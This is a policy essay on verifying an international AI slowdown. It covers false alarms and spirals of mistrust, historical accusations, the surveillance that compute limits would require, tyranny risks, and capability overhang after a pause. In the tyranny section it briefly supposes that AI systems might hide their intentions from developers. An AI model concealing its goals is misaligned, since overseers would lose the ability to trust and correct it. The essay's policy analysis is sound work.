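A government that treated every alarm as proof would be wrong about ten times out of eleven, even with a false-alarm rate of 1 percent, which is not especially bad. *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (Krawec, 2026) compares the options for AI with the methods of the IAEA, which usually aims for a rate of 5 percent or less when it checks nuclear accounts. At 5 percent, the inspection system would raise about fifty false alarms a year, and only 2 percent of its alarms would be true. The IAEA can accept this rate because an alarm in its accounts normally leads to more checking and not to an accusation.

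A second test would remove most false alarms if its errors were independent of the first test's. Suppose it has the same error rates and inspectors use it only on sites that have already raised an alarm. It would wrongly confirm one in a hundred of the ten false alarms, or about 0.1 a year, and correctly confirm 95 percent of the true ones, or about 0.9 a year. About 90 percent of the sites that failed both tests would therefore be cheating. However, the two tests together would catch the violator only 90 percent of the time, compared with 95 percent for the first test alone.

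This calculation breaks down if whatever fooled the first test also fools the second. The table keeps the same numbers but varies the chance that an innocent site fails the second test after failing the first:

| Chance that an innocent site also fails the second test | False accusations a year | Chance that a site failing both is guilty |
|---|---|---|
| 1 percent (independent) | 0.1 | 90 percent |
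| 10 percent | 1 | 47 percent |
| 50 percent | 5 | 15 percent |
| 100 percent | 10 | 8 percent |

Even a modest correlation between the tests removes much of the benefit of using both. Koopmanschap and Barten describe satellite images and power records as independent, and recommend combining them. This helps find hidden sites, since a building that looks ordinary may still use a suspicious amount of electricity. It helps less with false alarms, because nearly all the electricity a computer uses turns into heat. A cryptocurrency mine that uses a lot of power will usually have heavy cooling equipment too, so it would fail both tests for the same reason.

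Repeating a test has the same weakness. Baker and colleagues suggest following up an ambiguous finding by applying the usual methods more intensively at the suspicious site. This would expose a random error, but a data centre that runs bulk tests every night will produce the same misleading pattern of power use each time. Kimpson and colleagues acknowledge that false alarms at a real site could be correlated over weeks in this way. A better second test would examine something unrelated to power, such as the declared work itself.

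The probability of cheating after an alarm also depends on how likely the accuser thought cheating was beforehand. In the example, the chance of cheating at any site was 1 in 1,000. If American officials already thought there was a 1 in 5 chance of cheating at a particular Chinese site, the same alarm should raise their estimate to 96 percent. Chinese officials who knew there was no cheating at the site would find this confidence absurd and might conclude that the Americans had wanted an excuse.

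### How suspicion feeds on itself

The political scientist Robert Jervis described how such misunderstandings grow in *Perception and Misperception in International Politics* (1976). In his spiral model, two states both want security, but each sees the other's precautions as threatening. Each knows that its own intentions are peaceful and assumes the other knows this too, so it reads the other's fear as a pretence and the other's precautions as signs of aggression. It then takes further precautions, which seem to confirm the other's fears.

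Under an AI treaty, a single false alarm could start a spiral of mistrust. The accuser demands to inspect the site. The accused state suspects spying and offers a shorter visit, which the accuser takes as a sign of guilt. The accuser then quietly reassembles its best research team and prepares its chips for a large training run, in case the treaty collapses. The accused state's spies notice these preparations, so the accused state now has real evidence that the accuser may be about to cheat.

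Scher and colleagues write that leaders may have to weigh the danger that a covert project will build superintelligence against the danger of ending the agreement and building it themselves. In *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, Wagman (2026) argues similarly that if China held back while believing that American companies were secretly advancing, it would have every reason to break the deal; this would be so even if the belief were false.

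Jervis contrasted the spiral model, in which the other state is frightened, with a deterrence model, in which it is aggressive and takes concessions as weakness. Reassurance calms a frightened state but encourages an aggressive one, and threats have the opposite effects. A government that receives an ambiguous alarm has to choose between them without knowing which kind of state it faces.

### Inspections that reveal too much

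Letting inspectors see more could reduce false reports of cheating, but states often refuse. Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman explained why in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020). Inspections have to reveal enough to show that a state is keeping the agreement, but not so much that they help rivals defeat that state. If no level of inspection meets both conditions, the states cannot make a deal even when both would benefit. Coe and Vaynman found this problem in the naval and air rivalries between the world wars, in the Cold War and in Iraq after 1991.

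When Saddam Hussein obstructed UN inspectors in Iraq, outsiders took it as evidence of hidden weapons. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager et al., 2025) cites research suggesting that he obstructed them partly because he feared their findings could help foreign governments attack his regime. Such a fear can be reasonable. In 1999, American newspapers reported that the United States had used the inspections to listen to the communications of the forces protecting him.

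AI inspections could reveal model weights, algorithms and military uses of AI. Even a list of chip locations is sensitive, because a rival could use it to choose targets for sabotage or missile strikes. Harack and colleagues explain that this risk is smallest when an inspection reveals only whether a state is complying, or when foreign spies already know everything it would reveal.

Much current research aims to let inspectors check compliance without seeing an operator's confidential records. A secure computer could examine the records and tell inspectors only whether the records pass. Harack (2026) argues in *AI Verification* that new tools could make agreements credible without requiring states or companies to expose their secrets. The 2025 report judged that nobody could yet verify compliance with rules on data-centre computing, but that five years of serious effort would probably make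 it possible. Baker and colleagues warn that operators could probably get around chip-based and sensor-based methods until the technology improves.

If a check reveals only a pass or a fail, an innocent operator that fails cannot easily show why, so it may have to reveal more. Baker and colleagues suggest that inspectors might make the tests reveal more information, and finally read the operator's code themselves. A false alarm could therefore expose an innocent state's secrets, which the system was supposed to protect, and a rival could benefit from deliberately raising one.

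An accused state also has to prove that it isn't cheating. Harack and colleagues point out that a government can easily show that a capability exists, but has great difficulty showing that no secret team or building exists anywhere. Inspectors can clear a named data centre in a day, but they can never completely rule out secret work elsewhere in the country.

### Four accusations and how they ended

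Governments have faced false or unproven alarms before, with very different results. On 16 August 1997, seismometers recorded a small tremor near Novaya Zemlya, the Arctic islands where Russia had its nuclear test site. Russia had signed a treaty banning nuclear tests a year earlier, and satellites had recently seen activity at the site. American officials suspected a secret explosion and asked Moscow to explain. Academic seismologists placed the tremor under the Kara Sea, about 130 kilometres from the site, where an earthquake was much more likely than an explosion. In November the CIA announced that a panel of outside experts had concluded the event was not nuclear.

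The two pieces of evidence had seemed to support each other, but satellite images often showed activity at the site, so this activity added little to the case. The dispute ended fairly quickly because universities and foreign institutes had their own seismic records and could check the claim without Russia's permission. Data from inside a monitored AI cluster would probably be secret, so outside experts would have nothing to study.

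In August 1998, *The New York Times* reported that American intelligence had found a huge underground site at Kumchang-ri in North Korea and suspected it was a nuclear plant. Such a plant would have broken a 1994 agreement to freeze North Korea's plutonium programme, but nobody could check the site without North Korea's permission. North Korea at first demanded $300 million for a visit, then agreed to one in March 1999 as the United States promised more food aid. In May an American team found unfinished, empty tunnels that were badly suited to a reactor or a reprocessing plant. Inspectors found the same on a second visit a year later.

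The 1994 agreement survived, but it took nine months to settle the question. If a suspected AI project might finish in three months, an accuser would find it much harder to wait. The visits also showed only what was at Kumchang-ri. In 2002 the United States accused North Korea of secretly working on uranium enrichment elsewhere, which turned out to be largely true, and the agreement collapsed.

The mistaken belief that Iraq still had banned weapons led to the worst outcome. Iraq had destroyed most of its chemical and biological weapons in 1991, but it did so secretly and kept poor records, so it could not later prove that they were gone. UN inspectors listed large quantities as unaccounted for, and American and British officials treated this as evidence of hidden stocks. In October 2002, American intelligence officials stated in an assessment that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons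 and was rebuilding its nuclear programme.

Several sources that seemed to confirm one another were not independent. Nearly all the information about Iraq's supposed mobile biological weapons laboratories came from one Iraqi defector, code-named Curveball, who told his story to German intelligence and later admitted inventing it. His claims had reached Washington in about a hundred separate reports. Jervis, who later studied the failure, found that analysts had also taken missing evidence as a sign that Iraq was hiding its weapons skilfully. Saddam made the mistake more likely by leaving some doubt about whether he had weapons, because he wanted Iran to fear them.

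Inspectors returned to Iraq in November 2002 and visited more than 400 sites without finding an active weapons programme. The IAEA reported that documents describing an Iraqi attempt to buy uranium from Niger were fakes. The United States and its allies invaded anyway on 20 March 2003, and in 2004 an American-led search concluded that Iraq had no stockpiles of banned weapons at the time of the invasion. The war and the violence that followed killed well over 100,000 Iraqi civilians. The Bush administration had reasons besides the false alarm for wanting to remove Saddam, but the case shows that accurate inspections can fail to protect a country when its accuser has already decided what to believe.

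In the most recent case, which involved AI chips, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia in July 2025 to explain alleged security risks in its H20 chip, soon after the US government said it would let the company sell the chip in China again. The regulator cited proposals in Congress to track exported chips, and claims by American experts that Nvidia could already locate its chips and shut them down remotely. Nvidia denied that its chips had any back door or kill switch, and China published no proof that they did. Chinese authorities then discouraged companies from buying the H20, and Nvidia sold very few in China afterwards.

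Nobody has publicly proved or disproved the accusation. Beijing also wanted companies to buy Chinese chips, so the accusation may have been partly a pretext. Either way, it concerned the kind of feature an AI treaty might require. Scher and colleagues mention that American and Chinese officials could install kill switches in each other's clusters to discourage withdrawal. If a rumour about such a switch can stop the sale of a chip, governments would need extremely convincing guarantees before accepting a real one.

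### Would suspicion be worse without inspections?

Supporters of verification reply that rivals will suspect each other anyway, and that inspections at least give an innocent state a way to clear itself. Several of these cases support them. The visit to Kumchang-ri and the seismic data on Novaya Zemlya both disproved accusations. In Iraq, the inspectors were much closer to the truth than the intelligence agencies, whose estimates had become less reliable after inspectors left in 1998.

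During the Cold War, satellite photographs corrected a years-old false alarm without any Soviet cooperation. In 1957 American intelligence thought the Soviet Union might have 500 intercontinental missiles by the early 1960s, and fear of this "missile gap" helped drive an American build-up. In September 1961, after satellites had photographed much of the country, the estimate of Soviet launchers fell to between 10 and 25.

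The Biological Weapons Convention, which has no inspection system, shows what can happen when states lack the information that inspections provide. The Soviet Union joined it and then ran a huge secret weapons programme. Ken Alibek, a deputy head of the programme who later moved to the United States, said he had believed that the Americans were cheating too, until he toured their sites in December 1991 and found nothing. By his account, his superiors still wanted a report saying that the Americans had a programme.

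AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* argues confidently that on-site inspectors who could question employees and examine hardware would make secret training extremely difficult, and compares it to getting a plane off a runway without the air-traffic controller noticing. On-site inspectors would also help with false alarms, since they could investigate an odd power reading the same day, while a government relying on satellites might spend weeks arguing for access.

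The historical evidence mostly compares better information with worse, so it does not show that a treaty with inspections leads to fewer dangerous accusations than no treaty. Without a limit on training, a large cluster in China may worry American officials, but it does not break a promise or trigger a deadline for a response. A treaty would make the same cluster a possible violation, and under a strict treaty so would hundreds of sites that nobody now thinks worth a crisis. If the two governments were already frightened enough to consider sabotage, inspections would probably reduce the danger of a mistaken attack. Otherwise, the first false alarms could create that fear.

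## How much surveillance would limits on computing power require?

In the first years of a slowdown, inspectors would mostly watch chipmakers, cloud companies and a few thousand researchers. Critics doubt that monitoring would stay this narrow, because the computing power needed to train an AI model of a given ability keeps falling. They fear a long ban would end with governments monitoring ordinary people's computers, and perhaps with a tyranny that nobody could remove.

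### What inspectors would watch at first

Chip factories are the easiest part to monitor. TSMC makes around 90 percent of the most advanced processors, according to Scher and colleagues, and probably only two or three plants can run the process behind most AI chips. Two or three companies also make most of the specialised memory these chips need. Inspectors could follow each AI chip from the factory to its data centre and largely ignore the phone chips made alongside it, which look quite different.

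Monitoring data centres would take more work. Under the MIRI draft, governments would have 120 days to move every cluster above 16 H100s into a declared facility. They would update their registers every 90 days and give two weeks' notice before moving any AI chips. Scher and colleagues think that sites with 100,000 chips are easy to find but that those with fewer than 100 may be quite hard to find. To find the small ones, police might interview the technicians who build data centres. The world's roughly 20 million frontier AI chips could in theory fill more than a million clusters of sixteen, so the draft would let the technical body order countries to consolidate their chips, which owners could still use remotely.

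The number of people to watch depends on how broadly the authority defines AI expertise. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies employ about 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical. About 70,000 people attend the top AI conferences, and tens of millions may have some basic technical knowledge of AI.

Governments already do much of this kind of monitoring in other fields:

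| What inspectors would watch | Existing counterpart | What would be new |
|---|---|---|
| Chip factories | American and Soviet inspectors at each other's former missile plants, under a 1987 treaty | Permanent monitoring of a commercial industry |
| Chip sales | Export licences, including Western controls on sales to the Soviet bloc | Tracking of sales within a country |
| Data centres | IAEA monitoring of more than 700 nuclear facilities, with 1,400 cameras and 23,000 seals | Access to buildings full of private data |
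| Researchers | American secrecy rules for nuclear research | Interviews by foreign governments |

Nuclear inspection shows that constantly inspecting several hundred industrial sites is practical and can continue for decades. Inspecting data centres raises greater privacy concerns, because they may hold medical files, bank records and private messages, while a camera in a reactor hall records very little about the public. The draft gives inspectors supervised access to all the code and training data for any training run large enough to need approval. Its safeguards include access logs and a rule against removing data from the site. The main burden at this stage would still fall on companies, and few people would own enough chips to be affected directly.

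### A threshold that keeps falling

The limit of 16 H100s works by making forbidden training too slow to be worthwhile. Sixteen chips would take about four years to reach the draft's absolute limit at half their peak speed, or about five at a slightly more cautious 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second each. Scher and colleagues get two years because they assume a faster, less precise number format. Either way, few people would wait that long for a model that was already behind the frontier when they started.

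Now suppose that algorithms become three times as efficient each year. After four years, the same capability takes 81 times fewer operations, and the sixteen chips can train it in about three weeks:

| Years after the limit begins | Operations needed for the same capability | Time on 16 H100s | Time on one H100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10^24 | 5 years | 79 years |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10^23 | 7 months | 9 years |
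| 4 | 1.2 × 10^22 | 3 weeks | 1 year |
| 6 | 1.4 × 10^21 | 2.5 days | 6 weeks |

After four years, the authority would have to lower the limit from sixteen H100s to a fifth of one to make the training take five years again. A high-end gaming card has roughly that much computing power, so inspectors would have to start looking for computers in people's homes.

The timing depends heavily on the rate of algorithmic progress. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* lists three estimates of roughly 3× to 4× a year, and *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) estimates 3.5×. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* instead measures how quickly developers reduce the compute needed to match a capability that someone has already reached, which is closer to the situation of a person trying to reproduce a banned model. At 60× a year, sixteen H100s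 would need about a month to reproduce the model after one year of progress and half a day after two. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* also finds gains of several times a year but warns against trusting the exact figures.

The table doesn't show when small clusters would become dangerous. Scher and colleagues deliberately set their limit below the level at which they expect danger, so the authority would have some extra time. Some efficiency gains also appear mainly in very large training runs, so they would help a small cluster less. But chips, like algorithms, improve over time. Matthew Barnett, a critic of long pauses, argued in *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause* (2023) that a decade of ordinary progress might bring the price of computer hardware back down even if a ban raised it more than tenfold. The MIRI draft restricts research on better chips partly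 for this reason.

A group could also link many small clusters over the internet. In *The Closing Window* (2026), Peter Barnett, a co-author of the MIRI draft, suggests that governments might limit the memory of unmonitored clusters, lower the size limit again, or ask internet providers to look for the traffic patterns of shared training. He warns that skilled evaders might disguise these patterns. Looking for them would also extend monitoring from owners of AI chips to everyone with an internet connection.

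### Policing research

MIRI would rather slow the research that lets AI be trained with less computing power than monitor the computers in people's homes. Limiting chips would not by itself slow this research. In *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025), Peter Barnett listed 36 innovations used to train two families of open models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, and estimated how much computing power their inventors had used. About half could have been developed with eight H100 chips, and the MIRI draft leaves up to 16 unmonitored.

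The transformer is the most striking example. Its inventors used a machine with less than a tenth of the computing power of one H100. All their published experiments took about 4 × 10^19 operations, 1/250 of the draft's monitoring threshold. Inspectors who monitored only chips would therefore have missed it.

These figures leave out failed experiments, and the resources used to develop innovations have been at least doubling each year. If that trend continued, a typical innovation in 2028 would need about 1,000 H100s, and tight chip limits might slow research considerably. But researchers would probably learn to work with fewer chips, so an authority that wanted to stop algorithmic progress would still have to watch the researchers themselves.

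Under the draft, each country would set up an agency to keep in touch with people working on topics close to the forbidden research and punish those who broke the ban. American and Chinese officials could interview researchers, track where they worked, and place permanent auditors in organisations that used to do AI research. The ban would cover funding, teaching and publishing the forbidden research as well as doing it. Scher and colleagues say they dislike restricting research and hope to keep the limits narrow.

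Secrecy rules for AI research, unlike chip monitoring, would restrict what people may say and study. The closest American precedent is a 1946 law that made information about nuclear weapons secret from the moment anyone thought of it, even a private citizen. In 1979 the government tried to stop a magazine, *The Progressive*, from printing an article about how hydrogen bombs work. It dropped the case before the Supreme Court could decide whether the law violated the right to free speech. AI would be harder to keep secret because universities around the world already teach the main methods of machine learning, whereas nuclear weapons research began inside a closed government programme.

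Governments could also pay researchers to do something else. After the Soviet Union collapsed, an international centre founded in 1994 gave former weapons scientists peaceful work so that they would not sell their skills. Paying researchers would be cheaper and less intrusive than interrogating them, and governments could afford a few thousand AI researchers even at their present salaries. It would do little to stop a determined hobbyist, and Scher and colleagues concede that a few people with ordinary hardware could pursue a new approach to AI unnoticed. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) notes that governments rarely monitor algorithmic research now, partly because they lack the capacity and worry about harming innovation.

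The most serious problem is that AI systems can increasingly do this research. Peter Barnett writes that once they can automate it, restrictions on human researchers will be far less effective. The authority would then have to check what people were asking AI models to do, or make sure that chips ran only approved models. A model that takes 10,000 or more chips to train may run on a few, so small clusters would need monitoring too. If a slowdown began after AI could automate research, the authority might have to monitor everyone who used a capable model, rather than only the researchers it would have needed to monitor before.

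### The case that a ban would end in tyranny

Opponents of a pause argue that it won't work if enforcement is weak. They also argue that institutions strong enough to enforce it everywhere could make a permanent global tyranny more likely, which would itself be an existential catastrophe.

Matthew Barnett estimated a 10 to 50 percent chance that governments would impose open-ended restrictions that delayed advanced AI by more than ten years. He expects an AI pause to be extended by default, because developers cannot prove that a system isn't hiding its intentions. People who fear for their jobs might also want to keep the ban. In the past, a temporary halt to nuclear tests in 1958 led to a lasting treaty against most of them, and Germany's three-month suspension of nuclear power in 2011 became part of a complete phase-out. Other moratoriums have ended, such as the 1974 pause in recombinant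 DNA research.

Cheap training would make the ban harder to enforce. Barnett notes that one estimate of the brain's computing power implies that about 10^24 FLOP might eventually be enough to train human-level AI, and that this much computing cost around $1 million in 2023. Any country that broke the ban could become extremely rich. He therefore thinks maintaining the ban for more than a few decades would plausibly take a global police state, though he says this conclusion is uncertain. He also fears that the damage would outlast the ban, and gives the example of East Germans, whose political attitudes still reflect communist rule decades after reunification.

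*The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (Bostrom, 2019) contains the best-known description of such a police state. The hypothesis is that technology will eventually make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely unless the world changes how it is governed. At present, states can't reliably stop individuals from committing terrible crimes, no authority can make rival states cooperate, and a few people would destroy civilisation even if they suffered greatly for it. Bostrom imagines that physicists had discovered how to set off a nuclear explosion with glass, metal and a battery. Secrecy would eventually fail, nobody could confiscate all the materials, and punishment would not deter everyone, so governments would have to catch people while they were still preparing an attack.

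A government could make everybody wear a "freedom tag", a necklace fitted with cameras and microphones. Software would analyse the recordings and alert an officer to anything suspicious. Bostrom calculates that if the system cost $140 per person each year, it could cover the whole world for less than 1 percent of global output. He also considers building such a system and leaving it switched off until an emergency, but warns that this would amount to "turnkey totalitarianism", since a later government could turn it on.

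Bostrom does not recommend the tags. He concludes only that the possibility of an easily made catastrophic technology counts in favour of stronger policing and global governance, and he leaves open whether the dangers of those powers outweigh this consideration. Applied to AI, the hypothesis can support arguments for or against a ban. Enforcing a ban might require very intrusive surveillance once home computers could train dangerous systems. But without a ban, home computers would probably be able to do so sooner, and governments might then want the same surveillance to stop terrorists from training such systems.

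### From chip monitoring to general surveillance

Tyranny would take several further developments, and chip monitoring makes some of them more likely than others. Whether monitoring would grow into general surveillance depends mainly on how long the slowdown lasts. In the table above, sixteen H100s still need seven months after two years, so a pause of a year or two could rely on monitoring known facilities, unless efficiency improves much faster than threefold a year. If research restrictions cut annual efficiency gains from a factor of 3 to a factor of 1.3, it would take about 17 years instead of four before sixteen chips needed only three weeks. A ban lasting several decades would probably still reach that point.

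In June 2026, after Anthropic had called for the option of a pause, the Internet Governance Project, a university research group, repeated its earlier warning that an effective pause would mean "systematic surveillance and control of ICT [information and communications technology] capabilities worldwide". This fairly describes a long ban that had to cover ordinary computers, but it exaggerates what a short pause would need, since checking whether a giant data centre is training a model doesn't require inspecting phones or laptops.

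Supporters of chip controls reply that governments already license and inspect many dangerous industries, and that it is wrong to call such ordinary law enforcement a global totalitarian surveillance state. This argument is convincing for export licences and factory inspections. It doesn't settle how much surveillance would be needed later, because AI, unlike most dangerous industries, becomes several times easier to copy every year. Uranium enrichment still requires large amounts of specialised equipment after eighty years, which has helped to keep nuclear inspections narrow.

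Governments also sometimes stretch surveillance powers without any technical need. After the attacks of September 2001, the US Congress let investigators demand business records relevant to terrorism cases. The National Security Agency used this power to collect records of most Americans' phone calls, and the public learned of it only in 2013, when Edward Snowden leaked documents. Congress had set the power to expire in 2005 but kept extending it. Courts, journalists and legislators eventually reversed the policy, and Congress banned the bulk collection in 2015, but this took more than a decade.

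The Internet Governance Project cites encryption as another warning. From the 1970s the American government treated it as a weapon and spent decades trying to keep strong encryption from civilians, partly to protect its own ability to spy. The case shows that a claim of national security can turn a technical rule into a means of control, and that such control can fail. In 1996 the government moved most commercial encryption off its munitions list, and people now use it every day.

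### From surveillance to permanent rule

Widespread surveillance makes repression easier but does not cause it. Several democracies have closely monitored their citizens and still changed governments at elections. The danger is greater where courts are weak or the government already persecutes its opponents. An AI treaty could give such a government a respectable reason to buy more surveillance equipment. It might also accuse a dissident of hiding chips and search their home.

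The MIRI draft offers only limited protection against this. The United States and China would check each other's compliance, which should make it hard for either to misuse the international inspectors. But each government would police its own population, and foreign inspectors looking for chips would have little reason to object if a government also used its powers against journalists. The draft lets officials from a researcher's own country oversee interviews to prevent misconduct. In a repressive country, their oversight would mostly discourage the researcher from saying anything the government disliked.

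Permanent rule is much harder to achieve. *Risks of stable totalitarianism*, a profile by the career-advice charity 80,000 Hours, says a regime would have to dominate much of the world and then eliminate outside rivals, internal resistance and political change. A forum version, *Stable totalitarianism*, ranks the problem somewhat below the charity's top priorities because the path to it "involves multiple unlikely steps".

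The economist Bryan Caplan, who has studied why totalitarian regimes end, argued in a post on Econlib (2005) that their great weakness is succession. To keep up with free countries, a totalitarian state has to let its future leaders see how those countries live, and this may destroy their faith in the system. He therefore thinks the main political danger is movement towards a world government, which would leave no free countries to compare with. On Econlib (2008), he gave a 5 percent chance that a totalitarian world government would emerge within a thousand years and last at least another thousand. He warned that people who turn to world government to prevent other catastrophes could help bring about a totalitarian one.

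Caplan's estimate covers tyranny from every possible cause, not just an AI slowdown. But his argument suggests that a treaty between the United States and China would be less dangerous than a single authority with its own police and the power to overrule every government. A treaty would leave two rival governments with separate armies and the right to withdraw. Each would still have to compete with the other, and neither could impose its political system on the world. A single authority would remove this protection. Matthew Barnett thinks a long ban would probably need a world government, but that is the least certain part of his argument. The nuclear powers have limited the spread of nuclear weapons for more than half a century without one, though imperfectly, and the weapons would have been much harder to contain if they had become cheap.

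Caplan also thought the main technological danger was anything that solved the problem of succession. Advanced AI might do that, because a ruler could train a system to enforce the same policies indefinitely or use AI to replace the soldiers and officials who might otherwise rebel. A ban on superintelligence would keep the most powerful systems from everyone, including the government enforcing the ban. But existing AI can already search recordings and messages on a huge scale, and the MIRI draft allows people to keep using it.

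### Would tyranny be likelier without a slowdown?

Scher and colleagues argue in their main defence that a privately owned superintelligence would threaten liberty more than chip inspectors would. They propose restraining the new government powers through shared international control, narrow legal authority and public reporting.

The comparison is weaker if several companies and countries would reach superintelligence at about the same time, because they might keep one another in check. It also assumes that the ban works. A failed ban could leave governments with new surveillance powers and still allow someone to build superintelligence, perhaps one of those governments.

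Bostrom adds that a government that designs a monitoring system in a calm period can divide control among independent bodies and hide information that officials do not need, whereas one that builds it in a panic, after an attack or an AI disaster, may skip these safeguards. A careful early system could reduce the risk of totalitarianism by making a worse system unnecessary later, but it would also exist for longer and give more governments a chance to abuse it.

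Peter Barnett recommends that governments act early to locate existing chips, build tamper-resistant location tracking into new ones, and encourage small buyers to rent computing power from large data centres instead of owning it. If fewer chips spread into offices and homes, a later slowdown would require fewer searches. But people would then depend on a few large companies for their computing, and a government could use those companies to cut off its critics.

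## Would AI capabilities jump when a pause ends?

Better algorithms make a long ban harder to police, and they also accumulate while it lasts. If researchers keep finding improvements that nobody is allowed to use on a frontier model, the first developer to train one after the ban can use them all at once. Cheaper chips and bigger budgets would add to the effect. Critics of a pause fear that this overhang would produce a sudden jump in capability, which would be more dangerous than steady progress.

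Even a developer that used the whole overhang at once after a pause would probably only bring AI to the level it would have reached without the pause. The worry is that capabilities would rise too fast as AI caught up.

### Chips, algorithms and money

A chip overhang builds up as manufacturers offer more computing power per dollar and data centres install more machines. Installed chips are the quickest to use, because a company can move them from serving customers to research within days. Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose limiting the share of compute that companies use to make AI more capable. In their example, a company uses 64 percent of its compute this way, and they discuss a cap of 15 percent. If such a cap were suddenly lifted, the company could more than quadruple its research compute without buying any chips. Chips that haven't been made yet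 are much slower to use, because making and running them also requires factories, buildings and electricity.

An algorithmic overhang consists of training methods that developers have discovered but not applied to their largest models. These methods need no new factories, so a company could start using them within weeks and have a finished model a few months later. Some would probably fail at first, because nobody would have tried them at full scale.

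Whether unused algorithmic improvements accumulate depends on how the authority writes the limit. Under a cap on training operations, developers can use each improvement immediately, so few accumulate except methods that only help in very large runs. Under a cap on capability, more of them would accumulate. In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested common limits based partly on perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, object that companies would keep improving their algorithms and hold the gains in reserve. A rival could steal them, or the company could use them as soon as the limit was relaxed.

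Money could also build up during a pause, because companies would go on earning revenue from existing models. A government that had grown afraid of its rivals might also pay for a far larger training run than anyone had attempted before. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* reports that the compute used to train frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year. Epoch AI estimates that the performance a dollar buys has risen by only about 49 percent a year since 2023, so most of the growth must have come from larger budgets and longer runs. But the supply of chips limits what money can buy. The total computing power of AI chips sold each quarter grows about 2.5 times a year, so a developer expanding faster than that for long would have to outbid other users.

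### A five-year pause in numbers

Suppose a pause stops all frontier training for five years but leaves chipmakers and researchers free to work. Chips give 1.4 times better value each year, and algorithms become three times more efficient. After five years:

- chips give 1.4^5 ≈ 5 times as much computing for the same money
- algorithms need 3^5 = 243 times fewer operations for the same result
- together, a given budget goes about 1,300 times further

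Researchers call this combined measure effective compute, meaning the number of operations adjusted for how well the algorithms use them.

More recent estimates make the overhang somewhat larger. If chips' value for money improves by 49 percent a year, as Epoch AI estimates, it would be 7.3 times better after five years, and the total would rise to about 1,800. That rate is an average, but value for money hardly changed until mid-2024 and then roughly doubled as Nvidia's Blackwell chips replaced older ones.

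An estimate of threefold a year for algorithmic progress still looks reasonable, though it may be low. *The Price of Progress* (2025) estimated about the same rate from the falling cost of running open models, after allowing for cheaper hardware. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which puts many AI tests on a single scale, found faster gains than earlier studies but described its results as broadly consistent with theirs. If the rate is fourfold, as Amodei guessed in 2025, the five-year total is about 7,500.

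At MIRI's estimate of 60-fold a year, efficiency would improve nearly 800-million-fold in five years. That is not a realistic forecast, because the 60-fold rate applies to matching newly reached capabilities. There would be no new capabilities during a pause, and the easy efficiency gains on existing ones would run out.

If training compute grows fivefold a year and algorithms improve threefold, effective compute grows 15-fold a year. An 1,800-fold increase therefore equals about 2.8 years of ordinary progress. Even if a developer made that entire increase on the first day after a five-year pause, AI would be about 2.2 years behind where it would have been without the pause.

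The size of the jump depends heavily on what the pause covers:

| What stops for five years | Gain from chips | Gain from algorithms | Combined gain | Equivalent in ordinary progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier training | 7.3 | 243 | 1,800 | 2.8 years |
| Frontier training and most research on algorithms | 7.3 | 3.7 | 27 | 1.2 years |
| Frontier training, most research and all chip production | 1 | 3.7 | 3.7 | 0.5 years |

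The last two rows assume that restrictions on research cut efficiency gains to 1.3 times a year. If chip production stopped, the gain from chips might be below 1, because old chips would break without being replaced. Stopping chip production while research continued would help much less, leaving an overhang worth about two years. Restricting research is therefore the most effective way to prevent a jump, but research is also the hardest activity to police.

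The table assumes constant budgets. If chip production kept growing 2.5-fold a year and the developer kept buying the same share of it, the developer would have 98 times as much computing power instead of 7.3 times. In the first row, that would raise the overhang to about 24,000, or 3.7 years of ordinary progress.

The calculation also treats chips and algorithms as independent, but researchers need compute to test new algorithms. In *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, Whitfill, Snodin and Becker model this link and conclude that the length of the tasks AI can complete grows in proportion to compute growth. If they are right, a pause that also limited experiments would slow algorithmic progress and leave a smaller overhang. A ban on large training runs alone might speed up algorithmic progress and leave a larger overhang, since it would free chips for experiments. Their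 model also rules out AI improving itself through better software alone, which many supporters of a pause fear most.

### Have other technologies jumped after a pause?

The best-known search for historical examples is AI Impacts' *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?* (December 2023). Jeffrey Heninger examined several hundred graphs of technological progress, looking for cases where an outside event interrupted a steady trend and rapid growth then returned the technology to that trend as better inputs became available.

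The closest match was the land speed record. Nobody broke it between 1939 and 1947, because the Second World War had diverted industry to other work. Significant progress resumed only in 1963. In the meantime, engineers had developed jet engines for aircraft. Once drivers put them in cars, the record rose very quickly for two years, but it didn't quite reach the old trend and then stalled again. Few people had spent much money on the record, so people working on a more important technology might have adopted jet engines sooner.

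Fibre-optic cables and particle accelerators also improved in bursts, but technical difficulties caused their pauses. Alcohol is a better test because the United States banned it from 1920 to 1933. Heninger could not find good data on production costs, but Americans drank less after Prohibition than before it, which does not suggest that alcohol had suddenly become much cheaper.

One reader replied with the example of warships. The naval powers agreed in Washington in 1922 to limit their battleships, and the limits ended in 1936. By the reader's figures, the US Navy grew from about 2 million tons in 1940 to more than 11 million in 1945. It added 27 large aircraft carriers to the seven it had before the war, and the new carriers had much better aircraft because the treaty had not restricted aircraft design.

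Heninger concluded that the data were unreliable. They mixed warships with support vessels and seemed to be wrong by a factor of ten in places. A navy's tonnage also depends mostly on how much a country chooses to spend, and the United States would have built many ships for a war with Japan with or without a treaty. The example is therefore weak evidence of a technological overhang, but it shows how fast a frightened government can turn money into equipment, which matters for AI if an international crisis ends a pause.

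A 2012 advance in AI suggests how such a jump could happen, although it involved no ban. A neural network called AlexNet cut the error rate in an image-recognition contest from about 26 percent to 15 percent. Its basic methods were decades old, but its designers trained it on two graphics chips made for video games. These chips had been getting faster for years, and most AI researchers had not yet taken advantage of them.

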